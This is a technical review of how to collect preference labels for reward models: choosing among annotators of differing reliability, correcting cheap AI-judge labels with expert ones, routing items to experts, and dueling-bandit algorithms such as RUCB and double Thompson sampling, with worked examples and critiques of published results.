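Barnett and colleagues turn the idea into a selection method. The learner keeps a probability for every possible set of feature weights. Given a pair, it calculates how accurate these probabilities would be, on average, after an answer from each annotator, and selects the annotator with the highest expected accuracy. The researchers measure accuracy by either the squared error of the weights or the probability assigned to the true weights.

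They avoid a score that some active learners use to choose questions: the number of candidate weights an answer would rule out. A higher β always improves that score, even when the remaining beliefs are no more accurate.

The best annotator to ask changes as the learner makes progress. At first it is unclear which option is better, and annotators with a high β, who make few mistakes, resolve this fastest. Once the better option is fairly certain, the learner gains more from annotators who make some mistakes. In simulations, the best β fell steadily as labels accumulated.

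Those simulations had 21 annotators, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The annotators compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. In each of 100 runs, the learner asked about 100 random pairs. Both versions of the method estimated the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator, choosing one at random or always asking the one with β = 1.

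The set-up strongly favours less reliable annotators. Weights ranged from −10 to 10, and cleanliness and spiciness from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants typically differ by about 30 in utility. At that gap, even an annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, errs only about once in 400 comparisons, and one with β = 1 almost never does. Error-free labels can reveal the ratios between the weights but not their overall scale. The test's accuracy measures include the scale, although only the ratios matter for ranking restaurants.

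### When a less reliable annotator is worth asking

To find out which of two options is better, the learner should ask the most reliable annotator. At a gap of 3, the annotator with β = 2 gives the right answer 99.8% of the time and the one with β = 0.8 only 92%. The learner also needs to know the size of the gap when it has to weigh one gap against another. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends conferences to a student. Each conference publishes a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers. The system should recommend ICLR if application papers have a utility of 8 but ICML if they have a utility of 6, so it needs to know more than that the student likes application papers best.

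The advantage can also disappear if the learner chooses the pair as well as the annotator. The label depends on β multiplied by the utility gap, which is proportional to the feature difference z. So an annotator with β = 0.8 who judges a pair with difference z provides the same information about the weights as one with β = 2 who judges a pair with difference 0.4z. If utility rises steadily with length, for example, the learner gains as much from asking the less reliable annotator about an answer that is 300 words longer as from asking the more reliable one about an answer that is 120 words longer. If the pool contains a suitable closer pair for every wide one, the learner never needs the less reliable annotator. The learner is most likely to need one when somebody else has fixed the questions, or when there are few options and they differ widely.

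The learner also needs the correct value of β, because the labels determine only the product of β and the gap. If the true β is 0.8 but the learner uses 1.6, it will estimate a gap of 3 as 1.5. When one annotator judges every pair, this error halves all the estimated gaps and leaves the ranking unchanged. But errors in β can change the ranking if different annotators judge different pairs.

Finally, mistakes must become rarer as the gap grows, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Careless annotators break this pattern. If an annotator clicks at random one time in ten, a learner that assumes β = 1 will infer a gap of 2.9 from their 5% error rate on obvious pairs, even if the true gap is 10. Mistakes may therefore have little to do with utility on the comparisons where they should be most useful. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known and constant β, and that the model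 leaves out systematic biases and differences in taste.

### Deciding when an answer is worth its price

Barnett and colleagues' learner looks only one answer ahead, and it keeps asking until its beliefs are precise enough, without considering what the answers cost. Freedman and colleagues add the decision of whether to ask at all. They call the problem a Hidden Utility Bandit, and it consists of:

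- items, each with a utility that the learner never sees
- arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
- annotators, each with a known β and a price per question
- a rule that decides which two items an annotator compares
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

In the conference example, the items are types of paper, the arms are conferences and the annotators are professors. At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or asks an annotator. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and earns its utility, but isn't told how much it earned. If it asks an annotator, it pays for the answer and sees a preference label for two items. The learner tries to maximize its total discounted utility after costs. The items in each question are drawn at random, so the learner can choose when to ask and whom, but not which items to ask about.

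Their method, Active Teacher Selection, treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which some facts are hidden. The learner keeps a weighted set of guesses about the utilities and the arms' probabilities. Before each step, it simulates many futures. In each one, it assumes one of its guesses is true, tries out a sequence of pulls and questions, and adds up the rewards. Simulating every future to the end would take too long, so beyond a certain point it assumes it will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point. It takes the action with the best average result, observes what happens and updates the weights with Bayes' theorem.

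As the number of simulations grows, the chosen action approaches the best one given what the learner knows. Freedman and colleagues have no bound on how far the action might fall short of this when the number of simulations is limited, so they rely on experiments.

The main test of Active Teacher Selection used 20 conference-recommendation tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. Each task had three types of paper, three conferences and three professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a professor had no penalty except losing the chance to recommend a paper at that step. The test compared the method with simple baselines that mixed random recommendations with questions for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once and then recommended the conference that looked best. These baselines were meant to resemble common practice in RLHF, where developers finish collecting labels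 before training begins.

Active Teacher Selection earned the most discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. The baselines that explored for 100 or 200 steps found the best conference about as often but earned less reward while exploring. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Freedman and colleagues use in related comparisons, the first 200 steps account for 87% of the possible discounted reward, so a learner that spends them exploring has little left to gain afterwards.

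The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they consulted only the professor with β = 0.01. When two types of paper differ by 10 in utility, this professor picks the better one 52.5% of the time. Two hundred answers about one pair would leave the estimated difference uncertain by about ±14, while the decision may depend on whether a utility is 6 or 8. Active Teacher Selection could ask the professor with β = 50, who almost never errs. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of asking at the right times from the benefit of asking a much more accurate annotator.

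To isolate the choice of annotator, Freedman and colleagues also ran the same planning method with each question going to a random professor. This version earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference. Since two of the three professors were guessing or nearly so, about two thirds of its questions were wasted. Always asking the professor with β = 50 would also have avoided this, but the experiments did not include a learner that did so. The results are good evidence for avoiding useless annotators, but they provide little evidence about whether to ask a fairly reliable annotator or a very reliable one.

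When Freedman and colleagues raised the price of questions, the learner asked fewer of them, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

In a case study on COVID-19 vaccines, the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine, the items were symptoms, and the annotators were a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a PCR test ($62). Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with few tests. But a learner that picked among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more, probably because it had no testing costs. One goal of the trial was to identify the better vaccine, but the reward didn't count the value of knowing it after the trial ended. A project that wants to use what it learns later would have to add that value to the reward. Otherwise, the planner may skip most questions because they cost more than they add to the reward.

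The method lists possible utilities, which is practical for three types of paper but not for a reward model with thousands of weights. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximating the beliefs, for instance with several reward models that all fit the data, but leave this to future work.

### Choosing the question and the annotator together

A single β per annotator can't represent someone who knows economics well and music badly. In the model used by Liu and colleagues, each annotator has a separate β for each topic. Their method, *dual active learning*, chooses the comparison and the annotator at the same time. For every possible combination, it calculates

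β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

using the annotator's β for the topic and the current estimate of the weights. It sends the question with the highest score to the matching annotator, updates the weights with the answer and repeats. For speed, it can also choose the 50 or 100 highest-scoring combinations at once.

The method provably becomes D-optimal as the number of labels grows. In the long run, the determinant of its information matrix is at least as large as it would be for a learner that chooses only the comparisons or only the annotators and picks the other at random. The proof assumes that the features are fixed, the β values are known and all annotators share the same weights.

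In a simulation, they chose 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidate comparisons. There were five features, five topics and 20 annotators, whose β values came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2. The table gives the results for choosing one label at a time. Generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. The third column converts it into the number of labels each method would need to match dual active learning, assuming that every variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

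| What the learner chooses | Generalised variance (×10⁻¹¹) | Labels needed, relative to choosing both | Average distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 5.6 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Comparisons only | 41 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Comparisons only, Das and colleagues' rule | 282 | 2.2 | 1.99 |
| Comparisons only, Mukherjee and colleagues' design | 463 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| Annotators only | 2,571 | 3.4 | 2.16 |
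| Neither | 190,035 | 8.1 | 3.30 |

Choosing the comparisons accounts for most of the saving, and choosing the annotators as well cuts the labels needed by about another third. These ratios are rough because no method estimated the weights well. The true weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, so estimating zero for all of them would have been 1.12 away from the truth, closer than any method in the table.

The simulation tests Theorem 1 only weakly. Liu and colleagues' definition of the options implies a typical utility gap of about 0.25. With β values up to 2, the most reliable annotator is the most informative at any gap below 1.2, so for most comparisons the best choice would be the annotator with the highest β on the topic. Liu and colleagues did not include the natural baseline, a learner that always asks that annotator.

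They also tested the effect of wrong β values by adding a random amount, up to 1, 2 or 3, to each one in the selection rule. Performance remained stable, but this tests only overestimates. An underestimate could be harder to correct, because the learner may stop asking the annotator whose answers would reveal the mistake.

### The test on PRISM

Liu and colleagues then tried the method on PRISM. They took the first exchange of each conversation and treated the answer with the higher human score as preferred, which gave 42,306 comparisons. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, so the model has 308 β values. The features were 3,072 numbers from Gemma-7b-it, a small language model from Google. Each method could use 5,000 labels from the training set, which was four fifths of the data.

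To judge the reward models, they let each one pick its favourite among the two to four answers that PRISM holds for a question, and averaged the scores people had given to the chosen answers. Scores go up to 100, and the results are averages over 20 random splits of the data:

| What the learner chooses | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
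| Comparisons only, Mukherjee and colleagues' design | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, Das and colleagues' rule | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing both gave the best score, but it beat random choice by only 1.0 point with batches of 50 and 0.5 points with batches of 100. Liu and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. However, random choice scored almost 0.6 points higher with batches of 100 than with batches of 50, although batch size should make no difference to it. That change is larger than the advantage of choosing both with batches of 100.

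Choosing only the comparisons did worse than random choice, although it had clearly helped in the simulation. Choosing only the annotators also did worse than random choice with batches of 100. One possible reason is that 5,000 labels are few for 3,072 weights, so the learner chose its questions using a poor estimate of p. Another is that real labels may not follow the model the rule uses to compute its scores.

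The advantage was larger on some parts of RewardBench, a public collection of tests for reward models. With batches of 50, the method picked the preferred answer in 91% of the easy general-instruction comparisons, compared with 79% for random choice. On programming questions, it was right between 56% and 63% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

These results all depend on the estimated β values. The labels can't determine the scale of the utilities, so one β has to be fixed before the others can be interpreted. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the β of all 14 groups at 1 for one topic. This assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic, and the method can't detect any differences if they exist. They estimated the remaining values first and then held them fixed, so the labels for that step apparently come on top of the 5,000. In separate tests with three language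 models as annotators, they required each model's β values to add up to 10 over five topics, which means no model can be more reliable than another overall.

PRISM is also an awkward dataset for testing methods that choose whom to ask. Participants rated answers in their own conversations, so a comparison usually has no label from another group. A live project could send the same question to any of its annotators, but a learner using PRISM has to choose among existing labels or rely on simulated answers.

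The 14 groups may also want different things. A minority with different preferences would get a low β, just as Ana looked unreliable because she liked short answers, and the learner would then rarely ask its members. Each batch of labels from the other groups would make the estimated weights look more certain, with no sign that the learner was rarely asking the people who disagreed.

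## How should cheap labels be combined with expert labels?

Several crowd workers can be worth more than one expert if their errors are independent. If their errors all lean the same way, extra labels stop helping. The mean squared error of an average of n independently drawn labels is

bias² + variance/n

The bias is the difference between the annotators' long-run average and the right answer, and the variance measures how much individual labels spread around that average. Collecting more labels reduces only the error due to variance.

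Suppose a developer wants to know a new model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts prefer its answers to an older model's. The true win rate is 50%, but a cheap annotator who likes long answers would pick the new model 58% of the time. An estimate from 100 cheap labels is typically off by 9.4 percentage points. With 10,000 cheap labels, the typical error is still 8.0 points, the same as with 39 expert labels.

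Careless mistakes can bias a win rate too. If experts prefer the new model 70% of the time and the cheap annotator reverses 20% of verdicts at random, the cheap win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The new model still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin than with expert labels. Random reversals cancel out only when experts prefer each model equally often.

### AI judges as annotators

The cheapest annotator is usually an AI judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. Human labels can also be cheap. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. But labels from a lawyer or doctor cost far more.

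AI judges make both systematic and random errors. They tend to favour long answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports random error in GPT-4o-mini, which reversed 8% of its verdicts when its settings allowed its output to vary.

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons between language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices at about the same rate, so some of the disagreement between GPT-5.2 and people probably comes from human error.

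### Correcting the average

A few expert labels can remove the bias from many cheap ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general form of the method, which provides valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the cheap labels. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the corrected win rate is

(average cheap label on N items) + (average of expert label − cheap label on n other items)

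The n items must be a random sample from the same population, and each needs both a cheap and an expert label. In the first example, the cheap labels give a win rate of 58%. On the items with both labels, the cheap labels overstate the win rate by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate is about 50%.

The correction is unbiased, but it is only worthwhile if it is also precise. Its variance is

Var(cheap)/N + Var(expert − cheap)/n

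With plenty of cheap labels, the first term is close to zero. Suppose the win rate is 50% and the cheap label agrees with the expert 80% of the time, erring equally in both directions. The difference between the two labels is then 0 for 80% of items, 1 for 10% and −1 for 10%, which gives a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the expert label alone. The corrected estimate therefore needs 800 expert labels to match the precision of 1,000 expert labels used alone.

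The plain correction gives the cheap labels too much weight. The expert says "win" 20% of the time when the cheap label is a loss and 80% of the time when it is a win, a difference of 0.6, but the plain correction gives the cheap labels a weight of 1. Multiplying every cheap label by 0.6, in both parts of the formula, keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the variance to 0.16. The saving rises to 36%, so 640 expert labels are enough.

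The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

| Agreement with the expert | Expert labels needed, plain correction | Expert labels needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1,280 | 870 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 750 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 |
| 95% | 200 | 190 |

When the judge's rate of agreement is 68%, close to GPT-5.2's, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness and avoids it by weighting the cheap labels according to their quality. The best weight falls towards zero as the cheap labels become less informative.

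These figures assume an unlimited supply of cheap labels. With ten additional cheap labels for every expert label, the saving at 80% agreement falls from 36% to 33%. The developer then needs about 330 fewer expert labels but buys 7,400 cheap ones, which saves money only if a cheap label costs less than about 1/23 as much as an expert one. Labels from AI judges can easily be that cheap, but labels from crowd workers may not be.

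Another method estimates the judge's confusion matrix and uses it to correct the reported win rate. If a judge is right 80% of the time on both wins and losses and reports a win rate of 62%, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 70%. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) does this for several AI judges, using comparisons that people have also labelled, and accounts for the uncertainty in each judge's error rates.

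### Why high agreement can save little

Suppose experts consider 95% of a chatbot's answers safe, and a judge labels a random 95% of them safe without reading them. The judge agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and gets the overall rate right, but its labels carry no information about which answers are unsafe. Using them would not reduce the number of expert labels needed, because the developer can only find out that the judge is unbiased by comparing its labels with the experts'.

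In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when the expert-labelled items are a random sample, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and expert labels. In the win-rate example, ρ is 0.6, so the 36% saving is the most any such method could achieve.

A judge with high agreement can still have a large bias. If all its errors go in one direction, a judge with 80% agreement can overstate a win rate by 20 points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without correction, a judge would need over 99% agreement to guarantee that it ranks two models correctly when they differ by two points.

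They also prove that a judge can save at most half of the expert labels if it agrees with the expert no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task. Developers face this limit when they use an older model to judge a better one. The limit is less strict if judging is easier than doing the task, as it may be when comparing two essays. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

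Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of expert labels that a model judge could save on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the answer key supplied the expert labels. On MT-Bench, experts compared chatbots' answers, and GPT-4 was the judge. The largest possible saving was always below half on MT-Bench, and it exceeded half on MMLU only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but better judges will not remove the theoretical limit if the tested models improve as well, because the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model being tested.

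### Correcting labels used for training

Most projects collect labels to train a system, not just to estimate a win rate. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model favours the answer the annotator rejected. They calculate the average loss using AI labels on the whole dataset, then subtract the average difference between the AI-label loss and the human-label loss on pairs that have both labels. If a different model wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs, they reweight those pairs to match.

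For their main tests on summaries and dialogue, they began with people's original labels and reversed 40% at random to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models by comparing their answers with reference answers. In a further test on dialogue, Qwen3-30B stood in for the human expert, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was the cheap judge, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. Qwen3-30B also scored the results. The table shows the win rates when the models' output varied little:

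| Training labels | Summaries | Dialogue | Dialogue, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and expert labels mixed | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Cheap labels corrected with expert ones | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| Expert labels only, on every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed labels and full expert labelling when the errors were random reversals, and about 60% when they came from a real judge. The second figure is more relevant because random reversals don't favour long answers or any other feature.

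The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with expert labels. In the win-rate example, labels that agree with the expert 60% of the time could save at most 4% of the expert labels, and the plain correction would need 60% more. Xia and colleagues use the plain correction in these tests, so their results may be due mostly to the human labels. The results are good evidence against simply mixing the two kinds of label, but they don't show that the AI labels were worth adding.

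### Routing

Correction uses expert labels on a random sample. Routing sends experts the items where their labels should help most and relies on cheap labels for the rest. Suppose an AI judge has labelled 1,000 pairs with 80% accuracy, and an expert who never errs can check 100 of them. Checking a random 100 would fix about 20 mistakes. If the developer can find 100 pairs on which the judge is wrong half the time, checking those would fix about 50.

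Judges often err when two answers are almost equally good, and a wrong label there may do little harm, so counting corrected mistakes is not enough. Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), an early study of routing for preference labels, therefore looked at the effect on the reward model. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), their method predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to decide which comparisons go to people. They scored it by the quality of the reward models and by how well these picked the best of several answers, but did not test whether the gains carry over to language models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

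*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for probable mistakes in an AI judge's labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then reverses the labels that the reward model disagrees with most strongly, without human review, and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that seem most reliable. The process then repeats.

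They tested it on the dialogue comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues and the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs, or nearly 10,000, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how often language models trained on the resulting labels beat the model they had started from:

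| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Before the tests, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries). They then used the edited labels both as the human labels and as the standard for measuring accuracy. They argue that the original labels contain many mistakes, and training on the edited labels did give better win rates. But the editing also removed the cases that are hardest for a reward model to learn, so accuracy of about 90% is weak evidence of how often the method would match real annotators.

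The comparison with random selection doesn't isolate the benefit of routing either. Xu and colleagues' full method repeats human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the dialogue data after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method, although both versions sent the pairs they scored as most doubtful to people. The random baseline, as they describe it, simply added human labels to the AI ones, so much of its disadvantage may come from how it used the labels.

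*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined human and AI labels on a larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the initial data hardly improved the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 selected pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results support careful selection, but they don't show how much of the gain came from human verification.

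A router can also choose among more than two sources. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) sends each item to a cheap model, a more expensive reasoning model or a person. It tries to minimize expected errors within a budget for the reasoning model and a limit on the share of items people review. It was designed to check products against rules, where a model's answer is judged right or wrong against human reviewers' answers, a clearer standard than preference labels usually offer.

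Routing makes it harder to correct an average of cheap labels, because the items sent to experts are no longer a random sample. If an item had a 10% chance of being sent, the difference between its expert and cheap labels has to be counted ten times. The cheap labels could have any amount of bias on items that had no chance of being sent, and the correction would miss it. A router should therefore also send experts a few items that seem easy.

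### When the experts are wrong or disagree

All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Suppose the new model is really better in 70% of comparisons, an AI judge is always right, and experts reverse 20% of verdicts at random. Experts would then prefer the new model in 62% of comparisons, so the correction would change the judge's accurate estimate of 70% to 62%. The judge would also appear to be only 80% accurate, because it agrees with experts 80% of the time.

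Collecting several expert labels per item reduces this problem. The majority of three such experts would be right 90% of the time and give a win rate of 66%, at three times the cost. If the experts' error rates can be estimated, the confusion-matrix method can recover the full 70%. But the Dawid-Skene model requires annotators' errors to be independent to estimate those rates, and experts with the same training may make the same mistakes.

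Errors that expert and cheap labels share are harder to detect, because the difference between the two labels is zero when both are wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI annotators chose the longer answer slightly more often than people did. Correcting the AI labels with the human ones would remove only that difference. If people also choose long answers too often, that bias would remain.

Removing the effect of length from the AI labels is not a safe alternative. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested this on machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to have higher scores, and after the adjustment the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. Determining whether people were rewarding useful detail or mere length requires evidence beyond their labels and the judge's, such as Yang and colleagues' test in which lawyers compared answers with the length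 advantage reversed.

A second opinion helps only if the second annotator is likely to make different mistakes. When checking an existing label, *JABER* (2026) allows for persistent biases that annotators share and chooses the next check that should reduce the expected loss most. When experts disagree because they want different things, there may be no mistake to find. *Who Should We Listen to More?* therefore evaluates an allocation of human labels by how well the resulting data represents people with different preferences. An AI judge that matches the majority could have high average agreement and still need most of its human labels to come from the minority.

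## What changes when the learner must act while it learns?

An expert's label usually costs the same whether the two options are good or bad, but when the annotators are also the users, comparing bad options makes the service worse for them. Suppose a company installs a search engine on a customer's internal network and has several ranking methods to choose from. It could pay annotators to compare the methods and then switch on the winner, in which case only the final choice of method matters. Or it could switch the engine on at once, mix the results of two methods into one list and count which method's results the employees click. Every comparison that includes a poor method then gives some employee poor results. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, uses this case to introduce the dueling bandit.

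### The dueling bandit

In each round, the learner picks two of K options, possibly the same one twice, and sees which one wins. The win probabilities form a preference matrix, which does not have to come from utilities. Take three options with this matrix:

| Chance that the row option wins | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 50% |

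A is the Condorcet winner. Its margin over another option is its chance of winning minus one half, so 0.1 over B and 0.2 over C. The *strong regret* of a round is the average of A's margins over the two options shown, and the *weak regret* is the smaller of the two margins. (Yue and colleagues add the margins for strong regret instead of averaging them, which only doubles the figures.)

| Pair shown | Strong regret | Weak regret |
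|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0 |
| B and B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C and C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Strong regret suits the search engine because a poor method's results take up half the list. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) recommends weak regret when the better option determines how good the pair is. For example, someone who gets two drafts of an email and sends the better one loses little if the other is bad.

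The goal also determines what the learner should do once it has found the likely winner. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) finds the likely winner with a series of knockout tournaments, then does one of three things. If only the final choice matters, the learner stops. To keep weak regret low, it shows the winner in every round and tests challengers against it, which adds no regret as long as the winner really is the best. To keep strong regret low, it shows the winner against itself, because every other pair adds regret. The learner gets no information from these rounds, because comparing an option with itself is a coin flip whatever its quality.

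### Why always picking the favourite fails

Suppose the learner has compared each pair 50 times. A should have won about 30 times against B but has won only 24. A would win 24 or fewer times about 6% of the time. The other records match the true probabilities, so B now has a winning record against both A and C.

A learner that only exploits would show B against B from then on. Its estimates would never change, and it would keep losing 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. More users wouldn't help, because none of them would see A.

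Yue and colleagues avoid this by exploring first and exploiting only when the evidence is strong. Their learner compares a candidate with each remaining option in turn, drops any that are clearly worse and replaces the candidate if one is clearly better. They set the standard of evidence so that the chance of ending with the wrong option is at most 1/T, where T is the planned number of rounds. The learner must therefore know T in advance. The proof also assumes that the options have a consistent order and that A beats C by at least as much as B does. In the example, B beats C by more than A does, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

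### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, need only a Condorcet winner and no planned end. Their method, RUCB, gives each option an optimistic estimate of its chance against each other option:

u(i, j) = share of comparisons with j that i has won + √(α ln t / n)

Here t is the round number, n is the number of times the learner has compared i with j, and α is a constant above ½, which they set to 0.51 in their experiments. The second term is an uncertainty bonus like the one Padmanabhan and colleagues used to choose annotators, and it grows slowly during rounds when the learner doesn't compare the pair.

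After the unlucky start, the bonus in round 151 is 23 percentage points for every pair. The table gives each observed win rate, followed by the optimistic estimate in brackets:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48% (71%) | 70% (93%) |
| B | 52% (75%) | – | 80% (103%) |
| C | 30% (53%) | 20% (43%) | – |

1. RUCB looks for possible champions, which are the options whose optimistic estimates are all at least 50%. A and B qualify. C does not, because even its optimistic chance against B is only 43%.
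2. It picks one of the possible champions at random. Suppose it picks B.
3. It chooses the opponent with the highest optimistic chance of beating B. That is A, at 71%, ahead of B itself, which always counts as 50%, and C, at 43%.
4. It shows A and B and records the winner.

If RUCB had picked A as champion, B would have been the opponent, at 75%. Either way, RUCB compares the two options whose order is in doubt, and the new results start to correct the unlucky record.

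Suppose that after 450 comparisons A has won 192 of 320 against B and 56 of 80 against C. B's optimistic chance of beating A is then 49.9% and C's is 49.7%, so A is the only possible champion. Its strongest opponent is A itself, at 50%. RUCB therefore shows A twice, which adds no regret. It keeps doing this until round 531, when the bonuses have grown enough to lift both rivals' optimistic chances back over 50%, and it tests one of them again. It continues to make these checks indefinitely, but less often over time.

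The learner accumulated a total strong regret of 31.5 over the first 450 comparisons. A learner that kept choosing B would have accumulated 45 by the same point, and would continue to add 0.1 per round.

Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on up to 64 ways of ranking web pages, with simulated clicks. Its regret was a fifth to a tenth that of the best earlier method they tried. They also checked how often the assumptions hold. At least 97% of random subsets of the 64 methods had a Condorcet winner, whatever the subset size, but larger subsets rarely had a consistent order from best to worst, because some methods beat each other in a cycle.

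### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, explores through random sampling instead of an uncertainty bonus. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, do this twice per round, once for each option shown.

The belief about a pair is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. After 24 wins for A and 26 for B, it is Beta(25, 27), which puts a chance of about 39% on A being the better of the two. Round 151 then goes like this:

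1. The learner uses the same optimistic estimates as RUCB to exclude options that are unlikely to be the winner. C drops out, because it has an optimistic chance above 50% against only one rival, and A and B each have two.
2. It draws a win probability for every pair and picks the remaining option that beats the most others in this draw.
3. It draws new probabilities for each option against the one it has picked, which counts as 50% against itself, and picks the highest. It skips any option that almost certainly beats the first, since that comparison would reveal little.
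4. It shows the two and updates its belief about that pair.

Here are three rounds with plausible draws. C loses to both rivals in every first draw:

| Round | First draw: A over B | First option | Second draw | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | 55% | A | B over A 57%, C over A 26% | B |
| 152 | 44% | B | A over B 47%, C over B 18% | B |
| 153 | 46% | B | A over B 58%, C over B 22% | A |

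In round 152, the method shows B against itself, as the exploiting learner did, but it does not get stuck there because it makes new draws in the next round. As A's record against B approaches 60%, nearly every draw favours A, and the method shows A against A almost every time.

The exclusion in the first step guards against unusual cases. Wu and Liu imagine an option that beats every other option 50.1% of the time. A second option loses narrowly to it but always beats the rest. Random draws would usually give the second option more wins, so without the exclusion the learner could keep picking it for a long time. In their experiments, the exclusion rarely had any effect. On search data with five ranking methods and a Condorcet winner, double Thompson sampling had much lower regret than RUCB.

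### How fast regret must grow

For a Condorcet winner with fixed margins, the best possible strong regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Settling on the wrong option could cost an amount proportional to T, so the learner needs to keep the chance of that error near 1/T. By Hoeffding's bound, (ln T)/(2Δ²) comparisons are enough for a margin of Δ. Comparing the winner with that option costs Δ/2 each time, so the total is

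(ln T) / (4Δ)

For A and B, this is about 23 over 10,000 rounds and 35 over a million. When the margin is smaller, each showing of the worse option loses less, but the total loss is larger because the learner needs so many more comparisons to detect the difference.

Adding this up over all the worse options gives regret proportional to the sum of (ln T)/Δ, and no method that works on every such problem can achieve a lower order. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, found the exact limit for very long runs and a method that reaches it. RUCB's guarantee is weaker because it includes a regret term for every pair, and 64 options make 2,016 pairs. Wu and Liu reduced the main term to K log T, and Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, proved a bound of the best order without the extra terms in earlier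 guarantees.

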